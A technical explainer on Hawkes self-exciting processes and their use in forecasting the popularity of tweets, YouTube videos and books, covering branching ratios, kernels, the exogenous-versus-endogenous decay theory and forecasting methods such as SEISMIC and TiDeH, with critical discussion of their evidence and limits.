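# Hawkes self-exciting processes for forecasting the popularity of online content, and their limits

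## Self-exciting processes and the branching ratio

A Hawkes process, also called a self-exciting process, is a statistical model of events that happen at irregular times, such as earthquakes, infections or retweets, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Researchers who study online popularity use it to forecast, for example, how many views a video will end up with, given its views so far. An event in these models is one view, share or retweet. Some events are exogenous, meaning that they come from outside the audience, as when a news site links to the video and its readers click. Others are endogenous, meaning that they follow from earlier events within the audience, as when a viewer passes the link to a friend. The final size of an item is the total number of events it receives, in practice counted up to some fixed late date. A Hawkes forecast of the final size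 is the number of events so far plus the predicted number of follow-on events still to come.

The theory of Hawkes processes starts from event times. For a retweet cascade, researchers can often get the time of every retweet, but for a YouTube video only daily view counts are available, as *Interval-censored Transformer Hawkes* (2022) notes. Statisticians call such totals interval-censored counts because they give the number of events in each interval but not the time of each event. *Expecting to be HIP* (2016), which adapts the Hawkes process to daily totals, puts the record at only a few dozen to a few hundred numbers per video.

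Hawkes defined the process before the web existed, in *Spectra of some self-exciting and mutually exciting point processes* (1971), and suggested epidemics as a possible use. For decades hardly anyone except seismologists took it up. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics' obituary *Alan Hawkes* (2024) counts fewer than 100 citations of the paper up to 2000 and more than 2,400 since. Seismologists use a version called ETAS (epidemic-type aftershock sequence) to forecast aftershocks, and the US Geological Survey still issues software for it, *Aftershock Forecaster* (Van Der Elst, Barall and Milner, 2025).

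### Intensity

A point process is a random collection of event times t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on. The usual way to specify one is through its intensity λ(t), the expected number of events per unit of time at moment t, given everything that has happened before:

λ(t) = lim P(an event between t and t + Δ | history before t) / Δ, as Δ shrinks to 0.

If the intensity is 6 views per hour, the chance of a view in the next minute is about one in ten.

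In a Poisson process, the simplest case, the intensity does not depend on past events. With a constant rate λ, the gaps between events are independent and average 1/λ. Someone who has waited ten minutes for the next event has the same expected remaining wait as someone who has just arrived.

A Hawkes process lets the history in, through a sum over all past events:

λ(t) = b(t) + Σ φ(t − tᵢ), summed over every event time tᵢ before t.

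The background rate b(t) is the part of the intensity that comes from outside the process. The kernel φ(t) is the extra intensity that one event adds after a delay t, and it is never negative. We can write the kernel as φ(t) = n h(t), where h is the probability density of the delays and n is the area under the kernel. This area is called the branching ratio, and it equals the average number of events that one event directly triggers.

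Suppose outside views arrive at 2 per hour, and each view triggers 0.8 further views on average, with exponentially distributed delays averaging one hour, so that φ(t) = 0.8 e^(−t). Three views have happened: one an instant ago, one half an hour ago and one an hour ago. The intensity now is 2 + 0.8 × (1 + 0.61 + 0.37), or about 3.6 views per hour. If nobody else watches, it decays towards 2 per hour.

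### Three models that resemble it

A Poisson process can also have a rate that changes with time, for example high in the evening and low at night. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues, 2017) loosely describes the Hawkes process as a special case of this. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (Laub, Lee and colleagues, 2024) states that a process is Poisson exactly when its accumulated intensity is a fixed function of time, with no randomness. If an unexpected burst of views arrives at noon, a forecaster using a Hawkes model raises the afternoon's forecast, while one using a known Poisson rate leaves it unchanged.

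A Cox process, which Hawkes calls doubly stochastic, has a rate that varies randomly but is not affected by the events. For example, views of an old video may bunch together because its topic is in the news for a few days, even though no view leads to another. Such a process is hard to distinguish from a Hawkes process. Hawkes showed that a self-exciting process with an exponential kernel has the same covariances between event rates at different times as a suitably chosen Cox process, and therefore the same spectrum, so no analysis based only on these can separate the two. Bunched views are therefore weak evidence that people are passing a video on. Hawkes also worked through a case in which the outside driver is observed. In that case, the covariance between the driver and the events does distinguish events that excite one another from events excited only by the driver, which is a good reason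 to collect data on news mentions and promotion alongside the views.

The reinforced Poisson process does have feedback, in a cruder form. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling and Predicting Popularity Dynamics via Reinforced Poisson Processes*, developed it as a forecasting model and tested it on citations of physics papers. Its rate is a product:

rate = a × g(t) × (k + number of events so far),

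where a is the attractiveness of the item, g(t) is a function of the item's age, and k is a constant starting credit that every item receives. Past events matter only through their running total. Take two videos of the same age with the same parameters and 10,000 views each, one of which got its views in its first week and the other last night. Under the reinforced process their forecasts are identical. Under a Hawkes process the video with last night's views has far more follow-on traffic ahead, because each view starts its own clock.

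Bao, Shen and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling and Predicting Popularity Dynamics of Microblogs using Self-Excited Hawkes Processes*, compared the two models on 5,670 posts from Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging network. They fitted each model to the first six hours of a post's forwardings and forecast the next 42 hours. The Hawkes model had the lower average percentage error throughout, and more of its forecasts fell within 20% of the actual count. But they included only posts with more than 100 forwardings in the first 48 hours, so the comparison covers only posts already known to have spread.

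### Family trees

In 1974 Hawkes and Oakes, in *A cluster process representation of a self-exciting process*, proved that a stationary self-exciting process with finite intensity (stationary meaning that its statistical behaviour does not drift over time) has an equivalent description without any history-dependent intensity. One can build the same process like this:

1. Let outside events, which the literature calls immigrants, arrive as a Poisson process with rate b.
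2. Give each immigrant a random number of children, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean n, and place each child at a delay drawn from h.
3. Give every child children of its own by the same rule, independently of all the others, and carry on until a generation has no children.
4. Throw away the family relationships and keep only the times.

Each immigrant starts a tree of descendants, and the trees do not interact. A retweet cascade is a single tree, since the original tweet is the only arrival from outside and b(t) is zero afterwards. The view history of a video usually combines many trees.

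The expected size of a tree follows in a few lines. The founder is generation 0 and counts as one event. It has n children on average, each of those has n children on average, and so generation k contains nᵏ events on average. Adding up the generations gives

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1 / (1 − n), provided that n is below 1.

In 1971, Hawkes used a shorter derivation of the same factor for a constant background rate b. The long-run average rate r equals the background rate plus the rate of events triggered by earlier ones, so r = b + n r, which gives r = b / (1 − n). A fraction 1 − n of all events therefore come from outside, and a fraction n are descendants. *A Mixed Self-Exciting Process to Model Epileptic Seizures* (2026) interprets the branching ratio as this second fraction, the probability that a given event was triggered by another.

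If 100 people reach a video from outside, the expected total is 500 views at n = 0.8 and 2,000 views at n = 0.95. The last column of the table below shows how much a small error in n matters.

| Branching ratio n | Expected tree size | Expected total from 100 outside views | The same total if n is 0.01 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 200 | 204 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 500 | 526 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
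| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 | infinite |

These are averages, and individual trees vary widely around them. The table also shows why a forecast has to count every generation. The formula of Bao and colleagues adds only the events that the observed forwardings will trigger directly, so its forecast is lower than their model implies.

A process with n below 1 is subcritical. At n = 1 it is critical: every tree still dies out eventually, but the expected size is infinite. Above 1 it is supercritical, and a tree has some chance of growing forever. Real audiences are finite, so this can't happen in practice, but a fit to the first hours of a fast-growing item can easily give an n above 1. Raza and Smith (2026) point out in *Massively Parallel Exact Inference for Hawkes Processes* that the likelihood of such a fit is still valid for the period in the data. Extrapolating the fit to the final size fails.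 Rizoiu and colleagues constrain n to stay below 1 when they fit retweet cascades, because a higher value would forecast an infinite cascade. A fitted value just under 1 may therefore partly reflect the constraint.

Nobody observes which views triggered which, but the model gives probabilities. If an event happens at time t, the probability that it came from outside is b(t)/λ(t), and the probability that event i triggered it is φ(t − tᵢ)/λ(t). In the earlier example, where 2 of the 3.6 views per hour were background, a view at that moment would have a 56% chance of being an outside arrival and a 22% chance of being triggered by the view an instant before. These probabilities are only as accurate as the assumed background rate and kernel. If a news mention is missing from b(t), the fitted model will tend to attribute its visitors to word of mouth.

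### Kernels and marks

Two families of kernel dominate the literature. The exponential kernel is

φ(t) = n ω e^(−ωt),

where ω is the decay rate. The power-law kernel is

φ(t) = n θ c^θ / (t + c)^(1+θ),

where θ sets how quickly the influence of an event falls off at long delays, and c is a short offset that keeps the kernel finite at zero delay. Power laws came in from seismology. Omori found in 1894 that the rate of aftershocks falls roughly as 1/(t + c), and aftershocks of a large earthquake can go on for ten years or more.

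The two kernels differ most in how long an old event keeps triggering new ones. Rizoiu and colleagues fitted both to the first ten minutes of one retweet cascade about a *New York Times* article. With their power-law estimates (c of about 251 seconds, θ = 1.33), an event still has 2.6% of its direct influence left after an hour. With their exponential estimate (ω = 0.0054 per second), it has about four parts in a billion left. The power-law fit gave n = 0.92 and predicted a final size of 216 retweets, while the exponential fit gave n = 0.997 and predicted 1,603. The cascade actually reached 219 retweets after four days. Rizoiu and colleagues attribute most of the exponential fit's error to its high branching ratio, which is consistent with the formula for average tree size, since that gives 12.5 events at n = 0.92 and 333 at n = 0.997. One cascade chosen for a tutorial is not enough to show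 which kernel is better, although they report that the exponential kernel also predicted worse in their other experiments. The choice of kernel also determines how attention decays after an outside shock.

So far every event has had the same expected number of children. That is plainly wrong for Twitter, where a retweet by a celebrity reaches more people than a retweet by a private account. A mark is a number attached to an event that scales how much it triggers. In earthquake models the mark is the magnitude, and the expected number of aftershocks rises exponentially with it. For retweets it is usually the follower count d of the person who retweets, and Rizoiu and colleagues use the kernel

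φ(t) = κ d^β / (t + c)^(1+θ),

where κ stands for how contagious the content is and β for how strongly audience size counts. In the *New York Times* cascade the original poster had 12,122 followers and one of the retweeters had 193,081. At the fitted β of 1.01, the retweeter's post triggered about 16 times as many further retweets in expectation.

With marks, the branching ratio n becomes an average over the whole population of users. Follower counts d roughly follow a power law, with density proportional to d^(−α), so the average of d^β is finite only if β is below α − 1. As β approaches that limit, n comes to depend almost entirely on very rare, very large accounts, most of which will not appear in any given cascade.

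### The likelihood when every event time is known

To fit the model, a researcher looks for the parameters that make the observed event times most probable. The probability of the data builds up one gap at a time. After event i − 1, the chance that nothing happens until tᵢ is e raised to minus the integral of λ over that gap, and the probability density of an event at tᵢ itself is λ(tᵢ). Multiplying over all gaps, along with the quiet stretch between the last event and the end of observation at T, and taking logarithms gives

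log L = Σ log λ(tᵢ) − ∫ λ(t) dt,

with the integral running from 0 to T. The sum rewards parameters that put high intensity at the moments when events did happen. The integral penalises high intensity everywhere, including the moments when nothing happened. No formula gives the maximum directly, so a computer has to search for it, and the search can stall where the surface is nearly flat or stop at a local peak. Rizoiu and colleagues recommend starting it from several different points.

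The integral takes little computation, with one term per event for the usual kernels. The sum takes much more because each λ(tᵢ) is itself a sum over all earlier events, so one evaluation of the likelihood has to visit every pair of events. There are about 50 million pairs for 10,000 events and about 5 billion for 100,000. Ko, Zhang and Holbrook (2026) note in *Scaling Hawkes Processes* that ten times as many events require a hundred times the arithmetic. Searching for the best-fitting parameters takes many such evaluations.

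The exponential kernel avoids this, because e^(−ωt) factorises over successive intervals. Write Rᵢ for the sum of e^(−ω(tᵢ − tⱼ)) over all events j before event i. Then

Rᵢ = e^(−ω(tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁)) × (1 + Rᵢ₋₁), starting from R₁ = 0.

The recursion replaces the entire history with one running number, so computation grows only in proportion to the number of events. Raza and Smith recently ran it in parallel on a graphics chip, without approximation, and fitted the model to simulated sequences of up to 67 million events. Their method works for sums of several exponentials with different decay rates, which can combine short and long memory, but not for kernels in general.

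Ko and colleagues know of no comparable recursion for the power law. A crude remedy is to ignore events older than some cut-off. According to *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026), computation then scales with the number of events times the average number inside the window, but the cut-off removes part of the long memory that is the reason for choosing a power law. Computation is less of a problem for single retweet cascades, because most have hundreds of events or fewer. Rizoiu and colleagues fitted tens of thousands of them with the full double sum by running many cascades in parallel. The double sum would be much harder to compute for a video with millions of views, even if YouTube published the time of each one. Daily totals don't provide the event times tᵢ used in the formula.

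## External shocks and word of mouth: how attention decays

Interest in a subject can jump overnight or build over time. Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, illustrate both with Google search volumes. Searches for "tsunami" jumped after the Asian tsunami of December 26, 2004, and then declined slowly. Searches for "Harry Potter movie" were growing well before the film's release and fell at about the same pace afterwards. Crane and Sornette interpret the tsunami searches as an exogenous burst and the film searches as an endogenous one, produced by word of mouth.

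Under a Hawkes model with a power-law kernel, bursts set off by external shocks and bursts that grow by word of mouth fade at different rates, which depend on how close the branching ratio is to 1. A curve of daily views might therefore show both what set off a burst and how readily viewers pass the video on.

### The response to an outside shock

Suppose a news site links to a video and a crowd of readers watches it at once. Each of these views goes on to produce a cascade. The response function K(t) is the expected rate of follow-on views at a delay t after one initial view, counting descendants of every generation:

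K(t) = φ(t) + ∫ φ(t − s) K(s) ds, with s running from 0 to t.

The term φ(t) covers the direct children of the initial view, and the integral adds the children of descendants that arrived at earlier times s. Sornette and Helmstetter point out in *Endogeneous Versus Exogeneous Shocks in Systems with Memory* that after an outside shock, the expected activity is the usual background plus the size of the shock times K(t).

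If the delay density h(t) falls as t^−(1+θ), with θ between 0 and 1, most people who react do so quickly, but a few take months. The tail is so heavy that the average delay is infinite.

When n is below 1, the cascade does not change the exponent at long delays. Each of the nᵏ events expected in generation k happens after a sum of k separate delays. With such a heavy tail, a very long total nearly always comes from one very long delay, not from several moderately long ones. Any of the k delays could be the long one, so the density of a long total delay t is about k × h(t). Adding up the generations gives

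K(t) ≈ h(t) × (n + 2n² + 3n³ + …) = h(t) × n / (1 − n)².

The sum is finite, so views fall as t^−(1+θ), as they would if only the first viewers' direct contacts watched. Word of mouth beyond those contacts multiplies the number of views (by 25 at n = 0.8) but does not change the exponent.

At n = 1 the sum becomes 1 + 2 + 3 + … and has no finite value. What matters then is how many generations have had time to happen. Saichev and Sornette (2009), in *Generation-by-Generation Dissection of the Response Function in Long Memory Epidemic Processes*, show that this number grows as t^θ. The sum of the whole numbers up to t^θ is proportional to t^(2θ), so

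K(t) ∝ t^(2θ) × t^−(1+θ) = t^−(1−θ).

If θ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, individuals react sooner, since the exponent of the direct response rises from 1.2 to 1.4. Yet the audience's overall attention lasts longer, since the exponent of the total response falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Saichev and Sornette attribute this to quicker reactions leaving time for more generations, which more than makes up for each person's shorter memory.

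The argument holds only for θ below 1. For θ between 1 and 2, they find that the response of a nearly critical process stays roughly constant for a while and then decays as a power law with exponent 1+θ. The power-law fit to the *New York Times* cascade had θ = 1.33, so the exponent 1−θ does not apply to that cascade.

### Just below criticality

When n is slightly below 1, the early generations are all nearly the same size, and the response at first looks critical. Later generations are noticeably smaller, and the decay steepens towards 1+θ. Helmstetter and Sornette, in *Sub-critical and Super-critical Regimes in Epidemic Models of Earthquake Aftershocks*, give the time of the changeover as

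t* = c × (n Γ(1−θ) / (1 − n))^(1/θ),

where c is the short offset in the power-law kernel and Γ is the gamma function, with Γ(0.6) about 1.49.

The formula comes from taking the Laplace transform of the equation for K, which turns the integral into a product and gives K̂(s) = n ĥ(s) / (1 − n ĥ(s)). Long delays correspond to small s, where ĥ(s) is close to 1 − Γ(1−θ)(cs)^θ, so the denominator is approximately (1 − n) + n Γ(1−θ)(cs)^θ. While the second term dominates, K̂ is proportional to s^−θ, so K decays as t^−(1−θ). Once 1 − n dominates, K decays as t^−(1+θ). The two terms are equal at s = 1/t*.

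The table applies Helmstetter and Sornette's formulas to a video with θ = 0.4 and c = 10 minutes.

| Branching ratio n | Changeover time t* | Decay exponent one month after the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27 minutes | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 14 hours | 1.3 |
| 0.95 | 30 days | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 5 years | 0.7 |

The change is gradual, so a measured exponent will often lie between 0.6 and 1.4. In practice, "critical" means that n is close enough to 1 that t* exceeds the time span of the data. Helmstetter and Sornette similarly argue that, with n near 1, the available earthquake records would show only the slow decay.

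### A burst with no outside shock

A burst can also grow out of many small outside arrivals. Sornette and Helmstetter worked out the average shape of such a burst, given that activity was very high at time 0.

An arrival at a time u before the peak adds K(u) to the activity at the peak. Arrivals with a large K(u) help most, so the typical history behind a big peak contains extra arrivals in proportion to K(u). At a time t after the peak, each of these still adds K(t + u). The average excess activity is therefore

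excess(t) ∝ ∫ K(t + u) K(u) du, with u running from 0 to infinity.

Near criticality, K falls as t^−(1−θ). Each of the two factors of K contributes −(1−θ) to the exponent and the integration adds 1, so the total is 1 − 2(1−θ) = −(1−2θ). The same calculation applies before the peak, so views rise and fall symmetrically around it, with exponent 1−2θ on both sides.

The integral converges only if K falls faster than 1/√t, which requires θ below ½. In simulations with θ = 0.2, the average of 50 bursts followed the predicted curves closely, but a single burst of about 100 events fluctuated a great deal.

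The difference in decay rates between exogenous and endogenous bursts also depends on the process having long memory and being near criticality. With an exponential kernel, both kinds of burst decay in the same way. With a power-law kernel well below criticality, both eventually decay with exponent 1+θ. In these cases, only the growth before the peak could distinguish them.

### Book sales and YouTube

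The first tests on popularity data used books. In 2004 Sornette, Deschâtres and colleagues, in *Endogenous Versus Exogenous Shocks in Complex Networks*, estimated sales from Amazon's sales ranks, because Amazon kept its sales figures secret. One book jumped from a rank in the 2,000s to number 6 in under 12 hours after a *New York Times* article recommended it. A Nora Roberts novel rose and fell over about four months with no such article. Of about 1,000 sales peaks, they kept the 138 that a power law fitted best. The decay exponents formed two clusters, around 0.75 and 0.45, compatible with 1−θ and 1−2θ for θ = 0.3 ± 0.1. Since they saw no cluster near 1+θ, they concluded that n is very close to 1 for books. But they only looked at books that reached Amazon's top 50, which probably favours books that people recommend to one another.

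*The Dynamics of Book Sales*, Deschâtres and Sornette's longer account of this work, describes a *Star Wars* book whose sales rose slowly, as in an endogenous burst, but fell quickly, as after an outside shock. The cause was a film whose advertising had run for weeks or months. Before the peak, drawn-out publicity can look like word of mouth. The same doubt applies to the Harry Potter searches, since that film presumably had a publicity campaign too.

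Crane and Sornette studied view counts for nearly 5 million YouTube videos over eight months. About 90% of the videos either had little activity or had view counts that were statistically indistinguishable from a Poisson process. This fits an endogenous subcritical process, for which the theory predicts only noise, but it would also fit videos that nobody shares. The other 10%, about 500,000 videos, had bursts of views.

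Crane and Sornette sorted the bursts by the share of a video's total views that fell on its busiest day. A shock that soon fades puts nearly all the views on one day, while slow growth and slow decay spread them out. Within each group, they fitted a power law to the decline after the peak and recorded the most common exponent.

| Class | Peak day's share of views | Predicted exponent | Most common exponent | Nickname |
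|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous subcritical | 80% or more | 1+θ | 1.4 | junk |
| Exogenous critical | between 20% and 80% | 1−θ | 0.6 | quality |
| Endogenous critical | 20% or less | 1−2θ | 0.2 | viral |

Between the first and tenth days after the peak, views fall by a factor of 25 if the exponent is 1.4, 4 if it is 0.6, and 1.6 if it is 0.2.

The order of the three exponents is almost guaranteed, because a video with most of its views on one day must have declined steeply. Their values are better evidence for the theory, because a single number, θ = 0.4 ± 0.1, accounts for all three, and moving the cut-offs did not change the result. The theory of endogenous bursts breaks down above θ = 0.5, the upper end of that range.

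Crane and Sornette then tested the model without using the peak share. They took videos with decay exponents near 1.4, 0.6 or 0.2, lined them up by peak day, scaled each to the same total and averaged each group. The videos with exponents near 0.2 had clearly more growth before the peak, and the others had very little, as the model predicts. I find this the most convincing part of the study, because fitting the decline does not force the growth before the peak to agree with it.

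### What simulated bursts look like

The exponents for individual YouTube videos spread widely around weak bumps rather than forming three neat spikes, and some would imply a θ outside the range from 0 to 1. Mitchell and Cates (2009), in *Hawkes process as a model of social interactions*, asked how much of this spread a true Hawkes process would produce. They simulated 700 series for each setting, each starting with an outside shock of 5,000 views. θ was fixed at 0.4 in some settings and varied randomly around 0.4 in others.

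With θ fixed, the averaged series decayed with exponents close to 0.6 and 1.4, as predicted. A single cut-off on peak share also separated critical from subcritical series without error. That cut-off was 20% rather than 80%, but the two numbers are not comparable because the simulations' time step does not correspond to a day. The simulations included no endogenous bursts, so they did not test the "viral" class.

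Fitting individual series was harder. Fits that started at the peak gave subcritical exponents of about 1 instead of 1.4, because they included the slow early decay before t*. Skipping the first 10 to 30 time steps raised the typical value to 1.4 but widened the spread, because the tail has so few views that chance fluctuations can greatly change the fitted exponent.

Even so, the simulated exponents varied far less than those from YouTube, especially in the subcritical class. The fitting method does not seem to explain the difference, because least squares (which Crane and Sornette used) and maximum likelihood gave similar results.

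Noisy tails probably explain part of the gap. The simulated shocks were all the same size, while YouTube's bursts varied, and Mitchell and Cates found a wider spread when they cut the shock to 500 views. They suggest that keeping only videos with very large peaks might narrow the YouTube distribution. Differences in n between videos could also contribute, because the exponent moves gradually from 0.6 to 1.4, but they could not produce exponents well above 1.4.

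The simulations don't contradict the averages, so bursts may well fall into classes whose typical exponents the Hawkes model predicts. But they are evidence against the stronger idea that one Hawkes process, with the same θ for everybody, describes individual videos up to sampling noise. Fitting an exponent of 0.9 to a single video gives little information about its branching ratio.

### Whether slow decay means sharing

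YouTube's own records cast doubt on the idea that slow decay is a sign of word of mouth. Broxton, Interian and colleagues, who worked at Google and could see where views came from, studied 1.5 million randomly chosen videos in *Catching a viral video* (2011). They counted a view as social if it came through an outside link, an embedded player or an address the viewer entered directly, and as non-social if it came through search or YouTube's own suggestions. Among videos that peaked on their fifth day, the most social tenth rose and fell faster than the least social tenth.

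The two studies classify sources of views differently, which may explain some of the conflict. The Hawkes model treats a link on a popular blog as an outside shock, but Broxton and colleagues count it as social. One of their example videos had a late peak when a blog listed it among the year's popular videos, and they counted that peak as social. Conversely, YouTube's related-video lists depended on which videos people watched together, so earlier views could lead to later ones without anyone recommending a video. A Hawkes model would treat that feedback as endogenous. It is therefore safer to read "endogenous" as "earlier views led to later ones" than as "people told their friends".

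### Why a class is not yet a forecast

Knowing the correct class would still not be enough to predict the final size. If the rate of views falls as t^−0.6, total views grow as t^0.4 and never level off. The final total therefore depends on when the steeper decay begins, which depends on exactly how far n is below 1. That gap is hard to estimate from early data. Cascades with n = 0.95 and n = 0.99 both look nearly critical in the first days, but the average cascade is five times as large at 0.99.

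Crane and Sornette's scheme is also no use for classifying videos in real time, as Broxton and colleagues point out. It relies on the peak share, which is the busiest day's views divided by the total, and the final total is what a forecaster wants to predict. A video with 10,000 views on its busiest day and 12,000 views so far has a peak share of 83%, which makes it "junk". If it collects another 50,000 views over the following months without a busier day, its share drops to 16% and it becomes "viral".

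## Forecasting final size from the times of individual shares

A forecaster who has the time of every share can divide the shares still to come into those that existing shares will trigger directly and the descendants of those shares. Under a Hawkes model, the expected total is the expected number of direct shares multiplied by the expected size of the tree each one starts, 1/(1 − n). *SEISMIC* (Zhao, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2015) turned this into a method fast enough to follow popular tweets in real time, and later work used it as a benchmark. The methods that followed differ mainly in how they keep this multiplier from growing too large when n is close to 1.

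### From retweets so far to a final count

SEISMIC gives the intensity of retweets as

λ(t) = p(t) × Σ dᵢ h(t − tᵢ),

where the sum covers the original tweet and every retweet before t. Here dᵢ is the follower count of the account that posted at time tᵢ, and h is the density of the delay between a post reaching a follower and that follower retweeting it. The infectiousness p(t) is the probability that a follower who sees the post will retweet it. If the average retweeter has d* followers, the branching ratio is n = p d*.

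All tweets share the same h. To estimate it, Zhao and colleagues picked 15 tweets from accounts with so many followers that nearly all the retweets must have come from direct followers. The density of retweet delays was roughly flat for the first five minutes and then fell as a power law with θ = 0.242. On this curve, about 19% of the followers who will ever react do so within five minutes and 56% within an hour, while 20% take more than a day.

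The curve lets us estimate how much of the audience has already had a chance to react. Let N be the total number of followers of everyone who has posted or retweeted so far. Let Nᵉ be the same total, but with each account's follower count multiplied by the fraction of reactions that should have come by now. An account with 10,000 followers that retweeted an hour ago adds 10,000 to N and 5,600 to Nᵉ. If infectiousness is constant, its maximum likelihood estimate after R retweets is R / Nᵉ.

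A constant p would be a poor assumption, though. A finished cascade of 300 retweets has 301 members, and 300 of them are children of another member, so the average number of children is just under 1 regardless of the post's appeal. If the original poster's audience is of ordinary size, the estimate of p is therefore near 1/d* for every finished cascade, which can't be right for all posts. SEISMIC instead estimates p from recent activity. A retweet happening now gets full weight, and the weight falls steadily to zero for retweets half as old as the tweet. An hour after posting, only the last 30 minutes count. This also excludes the burst of retweets in the first minutes, which would bias the estimate upwards.

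The forecast then follows in three steps:

1. N − Nᵉ followers have yet to react, so existing posts should directly trigger p(N − Nᵉ) more retweets.
2. Each of those starts a tree with an expected size of 1/(1 − p d*).
3. The expected final count is R + p(N − Nᵉ) / (1 − p d*), provided that p stays at its present value and p d* is below 1.

For a tweet with 300 retweets, N = 90,000, Nᵉ = 75,000 and d* = 200, the simple estimate of p is 300/75,000 = 0.004. The table also shows two slightly higher values of p, and its last column gives the forecast with SEISMIC's corrections for a tweet one hour old.

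| Infectiousness p | Branching ratio | Direct retweets to come | Forecast from the formula | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0040 | 0.8 | 60 | 600 | 337 |
| 0.0045 | 0.9 | 67.5 | 975 | 342 |
| 0.0050 | 1.0 | 75 | infinite, so none | 347 |

The standard error of p is about 6% with 300 retweets, and larger with a moving window that uses only some of them. So p values of 0.004 and 0.0045 are only about two standard errors apart, but the formula's forecasts for them differ by 375 retweets.

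### What the corrections do

The version that Zhao and colleagues use for their forecasts is

R + a × p(N − Nᵉ) / (1 − g × p d*),

where a and g are correction factors that depend on the age of a tweet but are the same for all tweets of that age. The factor a is there because posts go stale, while the formula assumes that p never changes again. They chose a to minimise the median percentage error on a week of training data, which gave 0.80 at ten minutes, 0.56 at one hour and 0.33 at six hours. (They describe SEISMIC as needing no training, but both a and the delay curve come from this week.) The factor g allows for overlapping audiences, since many followers of a late retweeter have already seen the post. They did not estimate g. They found that it had little effect on accuracy and set g × d* to 20 throughout.

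This second correction removes most of the branching from the forecast. At p = 0.004, the denominator rises from 0.2 to 0.92, so later generations add 9% to the direct retweets instead of multiplying them by five. The corrected forecast hardly changes as p d* approaches 1, and becomes infinite only when p reaches 0.05. In practice, for a post like the one in the table, SEISMIC forecasts little more than a discounted count of the retweets that existing posts will trigger directly.

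After one hour of observation, the uncorrected forecasts matched the actual counts well on average, according to Zhao and colleagues, so the formula is not necessarily wrong by a factor of a. But the average is a bad forecast under their scoring rule. Suppose a tweet has a three in four chance of ending at 400 retweets and a one in four chance of ending at 1,200. Forecasting the average, 600, gives a 50% error in either case, while forecasting 400 is exactly right three times in four. Cascade sizes are skewed in this way, so the best value of a would be below 1 even if posts never went stale.

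### The test on Twitter

Zhao and colleagues had a complete record of Twitter from October 7 to November 7, 2011, with over 3.2 billion tweets and retweets. They kept the 166,076 tweets from the first 15 days that received at least 50 retweets. They used tweets from the first week for training and those from the next eight days for testing, and counted each tweet's retweets for 14 days to get its final size. The median tweet in the training week ended with 110 retweets.

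SEISMIC's median error was 25% after ten minutes and 15% after an hour. After an hour, the forecast was still off by more than 30% for one tweet in four and by more than 62% for one in twenty. SEISMIC's median error was about 30% lower than that of two regressions and two Poisson models, one of which was a version of the reinforced Poisson process.

SEISMIC would do worse on all new tweets than it did in its test. The test left out every tweet that ended below 50 retweets, which nobody can do in advance. Forecasts also began only once a tweet had reached 50 retweets, and by then a tweet that will end at 110 already has nearly half its retweets. Tweets get 75% of their retweets within six hours on average, so few retweets are left to predict in late forecasts.

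SEISMIC gave no forecast for 1.8% of tweets after 15 minutes and 1.3% after an hour, because it classed them as supercritical. These few tweets can be the ones that matter most. One of the most retweeted tweets in the test was a joke about Muammar Gaddafi's death that mentioned Justin Bieber. Chevrolet's account retweeted it about half an hour after it appeared, and SEISMIC classed it as supercritical for its first 70 minutes.

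Identifying the tweets that will spread most is easier than predicting their final retweet counts. SEISMIC placed the Gaddafi tweet on its list of the 500 most promising tweets after 30 minutes, while the regressions took more than an hour. Ten minutes after posting, the list contained 78 of the eventual top 100. For an editor or a moderator who only needs to decide which posts to look at first, such a list may be more useful than predicted counts.

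### Letting a post age

SEISMIC measures how infectious a post is now but has no model of how this will change. Kobayashi and Lambiotte (2016), in *TiDeH*, short for time-dependent Hawkes process, added one. They kept SEISMIC's intensity and delay curve, and gave infectiousness a definite shape:

p(t) = p₀ × [1 − r₀ sin(2π(t + s))] × e^(−t/τ), with time in days.

The exponential term models the post's ageing over a characteristic time τ. The sine term adds a daily cycle with strength r₀ and timing s. This cycle appears when most of the audience lives in a few neighbouring time zones.

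With p(t) specified for the future, the corrections become unnecessary. The expected retweet rate m(t) after the end of observation at time T solves

m(t) = p(t) × [Σ dᵢ h(t − tᵢ) + d* ∫ m(u) h(t − u) du], with u running from T to t.

The sum covers the posts already observed, and the integral adds the retweets still to come. The equation is the same kind as the one for the response function K, but it starts from a whole observed cascade instead of a single view. Kobayashi and Lambiotte solve it numerically in steps of six minutes. The solution gives a forecast for every hour of the coming week as well as the total, which is finite because p(t) decays to zero.

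Kobayashi and Lambiotte's model is harder to fit because it has four parameters per tweet instead of one. In simulations, they could not reliably estimate the ageing time or the timing of the daily rhythm from less than 24 hours of data, by which time most retweets have happened. So they learned r₀, s and τ from other tweets and fitted only p₀ to the tweet in question, which worked with one hour of data.

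Letting infectiousness vary with a tweet's age and the time of day clearly improved the forecasts. After one day of observation, the median error in the predicted retweet rate was 1.6 retweets per hour, compared with 5.6 for the same model with constant infectiousness. Forecasts of the final count made after six hours had errors about 30% lower than SEISMIC's. However, Kobayashi and Lambiotte tested only the 738 tweets in SEISMIC's data with at least 2,000 retweets, less than 0.5% of the tweets in that dataset.

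*Modelling superspreading dynamics and circadian rhythms in online discussion boards* (2025) adds both features to a Hawkes model of discussion threads, to describe more accurately how the threads grow. Superspreading, a term from epidemiology, means that a few cases cause a large share of the infections.

Chen and Tan (2018), in *Marked Self-Exciting Point Process Modelling of Information Diffusion on Twitter*, changed where the ageing enters. In SEISMIC and TiDeH, p(t) multiplies the effect of all past posts at once, so the number of children a retweet can expect depends on what p does later. Chen and Tan fix that number at the moment of the retweet. For an account with d followers that retweets at time t after the original tweet, it is

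γ × log(d + 1) × e^(−kt),

and the children's delays follow a power-law density h. The original tweet has its own parameter for how many retweets it triggers directly. The logarithm greatly reduces the role of large accounts: one with a million followers counts twice as much as one with a thousand, while in SEISMIC it counts a thousand times as much.

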